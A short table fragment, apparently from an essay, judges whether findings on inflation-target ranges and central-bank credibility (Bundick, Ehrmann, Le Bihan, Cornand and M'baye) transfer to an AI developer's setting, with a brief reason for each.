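| Expectations can survive a large miss if people expect a forceful response (Bundick and colleagues) | Transfers with changes | It applies only where the developer can still undo the harm |
| Forecasts respond less to current inflation under target ranges (Ehrmann) | Does not transfer | A model's abilities do not depend on what people expect |
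| A weak response inside a band can make inflation self-fulfilling (Le Bihan and colleagues) | Does not transfer | The mechanism works through expected inflation |
| Announcing only a range gave slightly lower, steadier inflation in the laboratory (Cornand and M'baye) | Does not transfer | The evidence is weak, and the simulated central bank could not be tempted |
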